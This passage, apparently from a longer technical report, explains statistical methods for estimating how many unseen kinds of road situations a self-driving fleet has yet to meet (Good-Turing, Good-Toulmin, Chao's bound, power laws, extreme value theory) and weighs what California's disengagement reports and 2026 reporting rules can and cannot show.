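In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) uses a formula that Good and Toulmin found later, which gives an estimate of 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, or 75 new species.

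In general, let $x$ be the further exposure as a multiple of the exposure so far, and $f_i$ the number of kinds seen $i$ times. The Good-Toulmin forecast of new kinds is

$$U(x) = x f_1 - x^2 f_2 + x^3 f_3 - x^4 f_4 + \dots$$

A kind with rate $r$ is absent from the first $t$ miles and present in the next $xt$ with probability $e^{-rt}(1 - e^{-xrt})$. Expanding the bracket as a power series turns this into

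$$x\,(rt)e^{-rt} - x^2\,\frac{(rt)^2}{2}e^{-rt} + \dots$$

Apart from the powers of $x$, these terms are the Poisson probabilities of having seen the kind once, twice and so on. Each observed count ($f_1$, $f_2$ and so on) estimates the sum of the corresponding probability over all kinds.

For the invented fleet, the forecast is about 10 new kinds in the next half million miles and 16 in the next million. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, derives prediction intervals for such forecasts, which had been an open problem. The intervals are exact only for large samples. For this log, they are roughly 2 to 19 new kinds for the half million miles and 0 to 33 for the million.

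The forecast breaks down when $x$ exceeds 1, that is, when the new exposure would more than double the total. The powers of $x$ then grow, and the sum is dominated by the most common kinds, which should have the least bearing on what remains unseen. If the forecast for the invented fleet covers the next 1.1 million miles instead of the next million, it jumps from 16 new kinds to about 3,200. Nearly all of that comes from the term $1.1^{85}$ for the kind seen 85 times, and the term would have been negative if that kind had been seen 86 times.

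Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the series by cutting it off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. Stopping one term later tends to turn an overestimate into an underestimate, so the errors largely cancel. They proved that such forecasts work for any distribution of kinds as long as $x$ is no more than some multiple of $\log n$, and that no method can forecast further without assumptions about the distribution. Their error bound depends on $n^{1/x}$, so a fleet with 400 events would need 160,000, the square of that number, to forecast twice as far with the same guarantee.

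Polyanskiy and Wu (2019), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, worked out how accuracy declines as the forecast extends further ahead. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case error, as a share of the further events, is about $n^{-1/(x+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of events seen so far and $x$ is the ratio of further events to those already seen. With 400 events seen, that is 5% for the next million miles, 22% for the next three million and 55% for the next nine million. Even the 5% error, on 400 further events, is 20 kinds, more than the forecast of 16. Most real distributions give smaller errors than the worst case, but the operator of a new fleet can't know that in advance.

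Published error bars may not show the problem. In one simulation, Eriksson used about 1,000 draws from the surnames in the US census to forecast how many new names would appear in five times as many further draws. Nominal 95% intervals around the smoothed forecast of Orlitsky and colleagues allowed for its variance but not its bias, and they almost never contained the true number. Intervals around Eriksson's estimator contained it 95% of the time.

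### Going further by assuming a power law

A longer forecast needs an assumption about the tail. If rates follow the power law of the previous section, the novelty rate is $a K/t$, where $K$ is the number of kinds seen so far. Good-Turing estimates the same rate as $f_1/t$, so

$$a \approx \frac{f_1}{K}$$

Eriksson recommends this ratio and notes Corbet's earlier observation that it seemed to stay constant over time. The forecast number of new kinds is then $K\left((1+x)^a - 1\right)$.

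In the invented log, $a$ is 25/60, or about 0.42. The power law predicts about 97 new kinds over the next nine million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 45 to 150 by Eriksson's formula. The novelty rate would fall from 25 to 6.5 per million miles. The interval accounts for chance variation in the counts but assumes that the power law holds. In tests on the text of *Hamlet*, butterfly records, online messages, genome fragments and trading cards, Eriksson found that power-law forecasts were not consistently better than the others, even at long range.

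People often argue for a power law by ranking items by size or frequency, plotting them on logarithmic axes, and looking for a straight line. Downey does this in *The Long Tail of Disaster* for the costs of 125 disasters and gets a nearly straight line for the top 100. These are measured sizes rather than kinds of event, but the statistical difficulty is the same. But Downey did not settle on a power law. A log-normal curve fitted most of the data but seemed to predict too few of the costliest disasters, and a related curve with a heavier tail fitted better.

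Much of that judgement rests on very few events. Downey writes that the log-normal model predicts 1 disaster in 1,000 will cost over $500 billion, while the actual rate is 16 in 1,000. But only one disaster on the list, Chernobyl, cost that much, so the rate is 8 in 1,000.

A straight line is weak evidence partly because ranking forces the points to descend in order, and taking logarithms flattens whatever curvature remains. The plot is least informative about the rare kinds of situation, which matter most. In the invented log, the 25 rarest kinds were each seen once, so they form a flat step on the plot. The counts also span less than a factor of 100, and a log-normal distribution could easily look straight over so short a range.

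Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out a better procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009). The analyst first finds the smallest value above which a power law fits well, and estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood instead of drawing a line through the plot. The analyst then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law and counts how many fit the law worse than the real data do. If fewer than one in ten do, the analyst rejects the power law. Otherwise, the analyst compares its likelihood with that of rivals such as the log-normal. With 60 kinds, this comparison would probably fail to rule out several rivals.

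The tally of kinds can also be used to check the power law, under which the ratio of kinds seen twice to kinds seen once should be $(1-a)/2$. The invented log should then have about seven kinds seen twice, and it has ten. The difference is well within chance, but this check does little to rule out other distributions.

### A minimum number of kinds

How many kinds exist in total is a different question from how many the fleet will meet in the next million miles, and a harder one. The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound in 1984. If $f_0$ is the number of kinds not yet seen, then, in expectation,

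$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

To prove Chao's bound, let $\lambda_i = r_i t$ be the expected number of encounters with kind $i$ so far, and give each kind the weight $e^{-\lambda_i}$, its chance of still being unseen. The weights add up to $f_0$. The weighted average of $\lambda_i$ is $f_1/f_0$, and the weighted average of $\lambda_i^2$ is $2f_2/f_0$. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so $2f_2/f_0 \ge (f_1/f_0)^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

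For the invented fleet, the lower bound is 625/20, or about 31 unseen kinds, which makes at least 91 kinds in all. There is no corresponding upper bound, because a million more kinds could exist, each so rare that the fleet would meet it once in a quadrillion miles, and the log would almost certainly be the same.

The bound, like the other methods, depends on repeats. After five million miles on either of Koopman's two hypothetical roads, the log would probably contain none. Good-Turing then gives one new kind of surprise per million miles, which is about right for both roads, while Chao's formula requires dividing by zero. But the first repeat comes, on average, at about the 13th surprise on the road with 100 kinds and at about the 400th on the road with 100,000. After 50 million miles without a repeat, engineers could safely rule out the road with only 100 kinds. Telling the two roads apart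 therefore takes far fewer miles than making either one safe, as long as engineers keep logging each kind of surprise after they have fixed it.

### Merging, splitting and clusters

All these estimates depend on how the engineers drew the classes. Suppose the kind seen 85 times is "roadworks", and a stricter reviewer decides that each of the 85 sites needed a different fix. Or suppose a more lenient reviewer decides that 20 of the 25 kinds seen once need the same fixes as kinds the fleet had met several times. The 400 events are the same in each row of this table:

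| Classes | Kinds | Seen once | New kinds per million miles | $a$ | Total miles to cut the novelty rate to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 25 | 25 | 0.42 | 52 times |
| Roadworks split into 85 | 144 | 110 | 110 | 0.76 | about 17,000 times |
| 20 rare kinds merged into others | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0.13 | 14 times |

The last column assumes a power law. Two reviewers reading the same log would disagree about whether testing can solve the problem. An operator that publishes a novelty rate should therefore also publish the classes it used, and preferably have a second team sort the events independently.

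Clustered events cause a different error, because all the formulas assume that events are independent. The events in Waymo's notice about freeway works, for example, fell on only three days. If nine cars meet the same burst water main in one morning, Good-Turing counts that kind of event as seen nine times, when it should count as seen once. If half of the 24 kinds that the invented fleet saw two to six times came from single occasions like this, the number seen once would rise from 25 to 37, and the estimated novelty rate would rise too.

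Counting occasions instead of cars fixes this. Eriksson describes a survey of tropical fish in which several divers may have reported the same animal, and shows that discarding repeats within a group loses no information about when new species appear.

Discarding repeats does not help when one occasion brings many new kinds at once, as a flood or a citywide power cut might. In Eriksson's extreme example, all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all or none, and forecasting becomes hopeless. The worst-case error of the Good-Toulmin forecast grows in proportion to the largest number of kinds that one occasion can bring.

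The order of events can also affect a forecast. Eriksson's forecasts for messages from a social network looked completely different when the data were shuffled, and good results on shuffled data did not carry over to the true order. Forecasts for a fleet that has just moved to a new city or changed its software have the same problem. Eriksson suggests forecasting from the first part of the data and testing the forecast on the rest, which any operator with a dated log could do.

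### Software testing as species discovery

These methods suit some kinds of software testing better than road driving. One is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds large numbers of generated inputs to another program to try to break it. Böhme treats each input as a specimen and the behavior it triggers as one or more species. The Good-Turing estimate is then the chance that the next input triggers a new behavior.

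If the fuzzer has not yet exposed an error, any input that exposes one must also reveal a new species, so the probability of exposing an error cannot exceed the probability of discovering a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability therefore serves as an upper bound on the remaining risk per input. For example, if a million inputs have exposed no error and 20 species have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input exposes an error is at most about 1 in 50,000.

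This argument only partly applies to cars. A fuzzer can draw its inputs independently, by a fixed procedure, millions of times, which a fleet cannot do. The bound also fails if cars sometimes mishandle situations they have met before, as Waymo's did with school buses, because the next failure may then be of a kind already seen.

One encounter may also be too little to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to machine-learning systems that process sensor data on local devices. It estimates how much of their use falls in states with too little data, including some they have already met. In the invented log, about $(f_1 + 2f_2)/n$, or 11%, of future events belong to kinds seen at most once, compared with 6.25% for entirely new kinds.

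### Is a catalogue of driving scenarios complete?

Meeting ISO 21448, the car industry's standard, requires some estimate of what has not yet been seen. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the standard as requiring the evaluation to demonstrate that "the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria". Koopman and Wagner warn in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that finding enough of those scenarios may cost too much if their distribution has a heavy tail.

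Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, propose a rule for when to stop collecting data. It is based on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many random draws it takes to see every type of item at least once. They add one hypothetical undiscovered type, with probability $p$, to a list of known scenario types and their frequencies. They then simulate random draws until every type has appeared, and find how many draws are enough in 95% of the runs. If the real data set is larger than that and no new type has turned up, they call the list complete for types at least as common as $p$.

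When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones, the number of samples needed is roughly $3/p$, because the chance of missing it in that many draws is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. The simulations needed about 3,000 samples for $p = 0.001$, 30,000 for $p = 0.0001$ and between 299,000 and 334,000 for $p = 0.00001$. One list was an exception at the larger values of $p$. It had 30 types, some of them already very rare, and needed 46,007 samples at $p = 0.001$. Only one of the four lists came from real driving data, and it had six types.

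The method tests for a single missing type, which is a serious weakness if the tail is heavy. At 99% confidence and $p = 0.0001$, one list needed 46,561 samples. If there were 100 undiscovered types, each with that frequency, the chance of missing at least one of them in that many samples would be about 60%. And 1,000 types with a probability of 0.00001 each would make up 1% of all driving without affecting the claim of completeness. Good-Turing estimates the combined share of all the missing types, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs.

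Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types does not seem to affect the result. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found that it can. They trained a neural network to categorise 9,841 three-second scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. With $p = 0.001$, a catalogue of 64 categories needed 3,853 samples, one of 128 needed 29,986, and one of 253 needed 35,773. By this test, the 9,841 scenarios were enough for the smallest catalogue but too few for the other two.

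The jump probably comes from a few tiny categories. A category with one scenario out of 9,841 has a probability of about 0.0001, so $3/p$ is about 29,500, very close to the number of samples needed for 128 categories. At $p = 0.00001$, where the hypothetical type is rarer than any of the categories, all three catalogues needed about 300,000 samples.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about real roads. Roßberg and colleagues balanced the data so that lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes each made up about a third of the scenarios, so the category frequencies do not match those on a motorway. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, however poor the match. A sofa in the fast lane would appear in the data only through the movements of the cars around it, and the network would assign those movements to an existing category.

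Other researchers measure coverage, the share of a given list that the data contain. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories from the highD recordings. Every combination of a category with one of 18 descriptive tags, such as a vehicle to the left, occurred at least 10 times, which counts as full coverage. But about 25% of the moments in the recordings belonged to none of the categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have covered all of those moments. Measuring coverage helps find gaps in a list, but a broad enough category can fill any gap, and the paper leaves completeness to future work.

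The choice of classes has an even larger effect in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), where Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues analyzed 113,767 segments of simulated city driving, 1,104 hours in all. When they classified segments only by roads, lanes and signs, the first 12,233 segments covered every class. When they added traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day, the same data covered 26% of the classes and left 3,702 unseen. Some of the missing combinations may be impossible or irrelevant.

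At an intermediate level of detail, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained 75% of the segments, and the other 160 contained the rest. Programmers had put every object into the simulator, so this long tail consists of rare combinations of things they had anticipated. We can learn little from it about how often a real car meets something they had not anticipated.

### Extrapolating a measured quantity

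Extreme value theory uses the largest observed values of a measurable quantity, such as braking force or flood height, to estimate the probability of still larger ones. For cars, engineers often use time to collision, which is the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or course. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) lists time to collision as a surrogate measure of safety, used in place of crashes when crashes are too rare to count.

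One version of the method looks only at encounters beyond a threshold, say those with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. Let $y$ be how far below the threshold an encounter goes. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that it goes further than $y$ is close to

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the heaviness of the tail. As $\xi$ approaches 0, this becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A crash corresponds to $y = 1.5$ seconds.

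Suppose a fleet has 200 such encounters in a million miles, and $\sigma$ is 0.3 seconds. The method predicts 1.3 crashes per million miles if $\xi = 0$, 3.5 if $\xi = 0.1$, and 0.2 if $\xi = -0.1$. If $\xi = -0.2$, it predicts no crashes, however far the fleet drives. Two hundred encounters are too few to tell these values of $\xi$ apart with much confidence.

More data does not always settle how often rare events occur. Downey fitted a heavy-tailed curve to about 800,000 earthquakes in Southern California and, by extrapolating, estimated that one of magnitude 8 or more occurs about every 43 years. The US Geological Survey forecasts one every 522 years.

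Extrapolating from near misses can still give an estimate of crash frequency in familiar traffic long before enough crashes have occurred to count. But it cannot estimate how many kinds of situation remain unseen, because its data come only from situations that the fleet has already met and in which the chosen quantity reflects the danger. For example, a car that passes a ramp-closure sign and drives into an empty work zone may have nothing to collide with for half a mile, so its time to collision would not indicate danger until it approached the workers.

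## What disengagement reports show

Estimating how many kinds of situation a fleet has yet to meet requires a log of events, sorted by cause, and the number of miles over which they occurred. The closest public record has been the reports California required from every company testing self-driving cars on its roads. Claims Journal (2020), an insurance trade publication, called the reports selective but said the US public had no other standardized measure of the technology.

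The rule took effect in September 2014 and appears in the California Code of Regulations as *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. It defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the car detects a failure of its technology, or when safety requires the test driver to take immediate control. Each January, companies had to report on the twelve months to the end of November. For every disengagement, they had to give the type of road, who initiated it, and what caused it, in language a non-technical person could follow. They also had to list the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month, so readers can calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

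The rule applied only to testing. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that companies did not have to report disengagements in simulation, in other states, or under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial driverless service. The deployment exemption left out a lot of driving. *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a California State Assembly hearing paper, puts Waymo's driving between 2023 and September 2025 at 61.5 million miles. All companies together reported only about 23 million test miles in the three reporting years covering this period, so more than half of Waymo's miles appear in no disengagement report.

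Once a company's cars drive well enough in an area to carry passengers without a driver, disengagement reports no longer include their miles there. The reports presumably still include miles driven with new vehicles or software, or on new streets. A company's reported disengagement rate could therefore stay flat even if its cars improved a great deal.

### The last full set of reports

The last full set covers December 2024 to November 2025. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles, about twice as many as in the year before, when the total was 4.5 million according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Nearly half of the 9 million were driverless. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog, in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, tallied three companies:

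| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These miles add up to 4.7 million, close to the state's total for cars with a safety driver, so they probably don't include driverless testing.

Zoox drove 94 times as far per disengagement as Nuro. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but if they were independent, its true figure is probably between about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement, still well ahead of Waymo's. A year earlier, Nuro had reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles. Chance does not explain the threefold rise in its disengagement rate since then either.

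Consumer Watchdog takes the decline as a sign that Nuro's technology is not ready for passengers. That may be right, but Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid for San Francisco, so its cars, streets or instructions to safety drivers may all have changed. If Nuro had moved to harder streets, the decline would mean that it was finding problems while a driver was there to catch them, which is the purpose of testing. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

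Comparisons over time are not much more reliable. The Robot Report, a trade news site, gives 11,017 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2018 and 1,923 for Zoox. By 2025, Waymo's figure had nearly doubled, while Zoox's had grown 32-fold. Part of the difference may be that so much of Waymo's driving was no longer included in the reports. Claims Journal reported that Apple went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019 while cutting its test miles. Such a large change in one year seems more likely to come from a change in what Apple counted or where it drove than from a change in the car.

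### Fitting curves to 479 events

Before December 2017, companies gave only monthly totals of disengagements. Since then they have given exact dates, which allows a more careful analysis. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, took the first 24 months of dated reports from four companies that tested heavily in California:

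| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 |

They treat disengagements as a Poisson process whose rate can change over time. If car $i$ drives $x_i(t)$ thousand miles on day $t$, its expected number of disengagements that day is

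$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\, x_i(t)$$

where $\lambda_0(t)$ is the number of disengagements per thousand miles on that day, for every car in the company's fleet. If the cars get better, $\lambda_0$ falls. The companies reported miles only by month, so the analysis spreads each month's miles evenly over its days.

Hong and colleagues then tried four shapes for $\lambda_0$. The Musa-Okumoto model is

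$$\lambda_0(t) = \frac{\theta_2}{1 + \theta_1\theta_2 t}$$

which eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, so that disengagements become rarer but never run out. In the Gompertz and Weibull models, the cumulative number of disengagements levels off at a ceiling if the car keeps driving the same distance every day. The fourth shape is a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces, which assumes nothing about how systems fail.

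The analysis compares the four models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, and a difference of less than about 2 means little. The next table shows how far each model's AIC is above the lowest of the four.

| Company | Musa-Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
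| Cruise | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pony AI | 20.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Zoox | 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Among the three standard models, Gompertz fits Waymo and Cruise best, Weibull fits Pony AI best, and Musa-Okumoto fits Zoox best. But for Waymo and Pony AI, the spline fits much better than all three. Their rates evidently rose and fell in ways that no standard model of software testing captures. However, all three standard curves for Waymo stay inside the spline's 95% confidence band, which is wide enough to contain curves of various shapes.

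According to the fitted curves, Waymo's rate fell over the two years from about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.05, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but the starting value depends on two cars that drove about ten miles a day and had all the company's disengagements in the first 200 days. Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars in a fleet disengaged more often per mile than others, and found almost no difference.

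### What a good fit would say about the tail

Each curve implies something about the kinds of situation still to come. The Musa-Okumoto curve corresponds to a power law with $a$ close to 0. A curve with a ceiling implies that there are a finite number of problems and that testing will eventually find them all.

The total for the Gompertz model after $t$ days, for cars that together drive 1,000 miles a day, is

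$$\Lambda_0(t) = \theta_1\left(\theta_3^{\,\theta_2^{\,t}} - \theta_3\right)$$

Since $\theta_2$ is less than 1, the total approaches $\theta_1(1-\theta_3)$. With the published estimates for Waymo, this limit is 86 disengagements, 60 of them in the first two years, so the curve predicts 26 more however long the cars keep driving. The Musa-Okumoto curve predicts an unlimited number. The two curves' AIC values differ by 0.08, so 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles were not enough to determine whether Waymo's total has a limit.

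Later reports provide a rough check on the models. Extended to the middle of 2025, the Gompertz curve for Waymo predicts about one disengagement per two million miles. Waymo reported one per 19,234 miles, roughly a hundred times as many. This is not an entirely fair test of the model, because Waymo's test driving in 2025 was probably different from its test driving in 2019. The best model for Zoox predicted too many disengagements. It had a constant rate of one per 1,700 miles, but by 2025 the company reported one per 61,000.

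With the same published estimates, the Gompertz curve, which is the best of the standard curves for Waymo, rises from 0.076 to 0.094 disengagements per thousand miles over the first eight months and then falls. If engineers fix each kind of situation after the first encounter, and nothing else changes, the rate can only fall, whatever the mixture of common and rare kinds. A tail of rare situations therefore could not produce this curve by itself.

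Something else was changing, probably the software. Companies release new versions throughout the year, and a new version may fix many situations at once or break some that used to work. The models also measure time in calendar days, whereas the theory of the tail depends on the total miles a fleet has driven. Days and miles are interchangeable only if the fleet drives about the same distance each day and has no earlier experience.

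Cruise's disengagement rate fell about fourfold over 1.28 million miles. If fixing one kind of problem at a time explained the whole improvement, a value of $a$ near 0 would require a fourfold increase in total miles, so Cruise would have had about 430,000 relevant miles beforehand. With $a = 0.5$, total miles would have to increase 16-fold, so Cruise would have had only about 85,000. Cruise had been in California's testing program since 2016 and may well have driven more than that. So either the tail was fairly light or the rate fell for reasons that have little to do with the tail, such as better general driving or safety drivers who had learnt to trust the cars. The reports don't contain enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

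Waymo, which started testing in 2009, presents the opposite difficulty. If its earlier driving amounted to ten times the 2.71 million miles in the study, the model predicts that the rate would fall over the two years by 9% for $a$ near 0 and by 2% for $a = 0.8$. The study's 224 events are too few to detect a difference that small.

A reanalysis of the same events makes the uncertainty clearer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, used the cleaned data that Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) had placed in a public repository for *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*. They grouped the events by company and month and estimated how much each company's rate changed per month. They also checked an assumption behind the error bars, that the events follow a Poisson process, in which the variance of a monthly count equals its mean.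 If $y$ is the actual count for a month and $\mu$ is the count the model predicts, the sum of $(y-\mu)^2/\mu$ over all months, divided by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters, should be close to 1. It was about 1.1 for Cruise and Zoox, 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI.

This excess is overdispersion. Events came in bursts, so they carry less information than their number suggests: Pony AI's 43 disengagements are worth about 14 independent ones. Pan and colleagues widened the standard errors by the square root of the excess:

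| Company | Change in rate per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 1.6 points |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.1 points |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 3.6 points |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 2.3 points |

Cruise and Pony AI still improved, but Waymo's improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero. Over the whole two years, Waymo's 95% interval runs from a 72% fall to a 28% rise, which is compatible with any value of $a$ between 0 and 1. Zoox's interval is even wider, from a fall of more than half to a rise of more than threefold, so its flat curve does not show that testing had reached a ceiling.

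Pan and colleagues do not explain the bursts, but suggest changes in the fleet or its routes as possible reasons. A burst could also occur when many cars meet the same unanticipated situation, such as a flooded junction or a parade. Only the descriptions of what caused the disengagements could show whether this happened.

### What caused the disengagements

Several studies have sorted those descriptions by cause. According to Hong and colleagues' summary, Lv and colleagues (2018) found that software issues and limitations were the most common reasons for disengagement in the reports for 2014 and 2015. In a University of Michigan thesis, Zhang (2021) used a language model to classify the descriptions from 2014 to 2020. Zhang found that errors in perception, localization and mapping, planning, and control caused more than 75% of the disengagements, and that test drivers initiated more than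 80%.

The large share of failures in these four categories is unsurprising, because perceiving the road, locating the car, planning a path and controlling the wheels are nearly everything a self-driving system does. The categories also name the part of the system that failed, not what was happening on the road. If a car misjudges a worker holding a stop sign, an engineer might blame perception for not noticing the worker's hand or planning for setting off too soon. Low sun and an unfamiliar vehicle can both end up under "perception", although they need different fixes. The studies therefore give no usable figure for how many disengagements came from situations nobody had anticipated.

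Some disengagements involve nothing unusual on the road. The State Assembly's paper describes a Pony AI test car that hit a centre divider and a sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The software had treated a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The fault certainly surprised the engineers, but no catalogue of road situations would have included it.

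The largest obstacle is the limited descriptions in the reports. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined the reports for 2022 and 2023 and found distinct descriptions in only 4% of them. It still built a typology with 38 attributes, grouped into six categories for the driving system and one for everything else. But because the descriptions gave so little detail, the attributes mostly record what the system failed to do rather than the root cause.

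The Good-Turing estimate, the share of events whose kind appears only once, does not work on such texts because it reflects how engineers write their reports. If only 4% of reports have a unique description, the estimate cannot exceed 4%, whatever situations the cars met. If a company's engineers wrote a new sentence every time, its estimate would be near 100%.

The reports give an upper limit on how often supervised cars met new kinds of situations that led to a reported takeover. If each of Waymo's 174 disengagements in the last set involved a new kind of situation, the rate was about 52 per million miles. If only 4% did, the rate was about two per million. For Zoox, the upper limit is 16 per million. These limits leave out new situations that the car handled by itself and those that it handled badly without the driver stepping in.

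### Why companies and critics rejected the metric

With a single number for each company, people were bound to rank them. Companies that ranked poorly had reason to dislike the number, but their objections were mostly sound. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, by the law firm Fenwick, reports the companies' complaint that the figures ignore differences in testing strategy. It adds that the metric rewards testing in easy conditions, and testing on real roads even where simulation would teach engineers more.

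Companies have a strong incentive to test on easier roads. If a company's cars disengage once per 1,000 miles downtown and once per 50,000 miles in the suburbs, moving from testing only downtown to driving 90% of its miles in the suburbs would raise its figure from 1,000 miles per disengagement to about 8,500, with no change to the cars or software. The company would also find new downtown problems at a tenth of the former rate.

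Companies also disagreed on what to count. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a messy statistic because different teams report different things, and The Robot Report made the same point about the 2023 reports. The California DMV's old regulation covered only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety, but the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. A company that followed the regulation's wording would have reported far fewer events than one that followed the department's later reading.

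Disengagement rates also depend on the safety drivers. They initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in the Department of Transportation's study, in some cases out of caution. If a company tells its drivers to wait a second longer before taking over, its rate falls. Pan and colleagues point out that if a driver doesn't notice the car doing something dangerous, there is no disengagement to report.

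The DMV concluded that the reports offered no meaningful insight into safety. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is less clear that the reports are unhelpful for studying novelty. A safety driver often takes over because the scene ahead looks strange and the car's next move is hard to predict. Precautionary takeovers are therefore probably among the better places to look for unfamiliar situations, if someone records what the driver saw. For this purpose, better descriptions might have been more useful than a new definition of a disengagement.

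### What California asks for now

New rules took effect on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must file besides crash reports, which every permit holder owes:

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Driverless deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly | No | No |
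| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |
| Immobilizations | No | Monthly | Quarterly |

Companies that deploy cars in which a person must stay ready to take over also report system failures every quarter. Monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Neither the old series of reports nor the new one is likely to cover driving between December 2025 and the summer of 2026.

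Deployed fleets must now report their miles, which is the most useful change for measuring exposure. They must also report immobilizations, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue unless someone retrieves or drives it. The disengagement rule required neither report for deployed cars.

A hard-braking event occurs when a car on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared (about half that of a falling object) for at least half a second. This definition leaves much less to the judgement of the company or the safety driver. Each report gives the size of the slowdown and the type of object that triggered it, according to the State Assembly's paper. Since these are measurements beyond a fixed threshold, statisticians could apply extreme value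 theory to them, but only to learn how braking events vary in size. They could learn little from the data about cars that fail to brake when they should. The figures will also exclude most of Waymo's driving, because deployed cars are exempt.

The direct successor to the disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", the DMV's term for a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies report such a failure only if a person took over in response. A takeover because the driver felt uneasy no longer counts. A takeover also seems not to count if the hardware and software worked as designed but the design couldn't handle the scene ahead well, unless the company regards that as degraded performance. The wording is loose enough that companies may again interpret it differently.

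The new form is less useful than the old one for counting kinds of situation. Under the old rule, companies had to give an account of the facts, though they seldom gave a useful one. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* still mentions a description in plain language, but the entry consists of code numbers for nine broad causes, such as software, weather, construction and other road users' actions. If a car misread a worker's hand-held stop sign, the entry would be a 6 for construction, perhaps with a 1 for software.

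## What requests for remote help and stopped vehicles show

A driverless taxi has no safety driver to take over, so when its software can't confidently choose what to do, it contacts a person in an office. Records of these requests and what prompted them would be the closest thing to a direct log of situations unfamiliar to the software. The companies keep such records but publish very little from them.

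### How a car gets help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how their remote assistance works. All seven, including the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), sent replies that describe broadly similar procedures.

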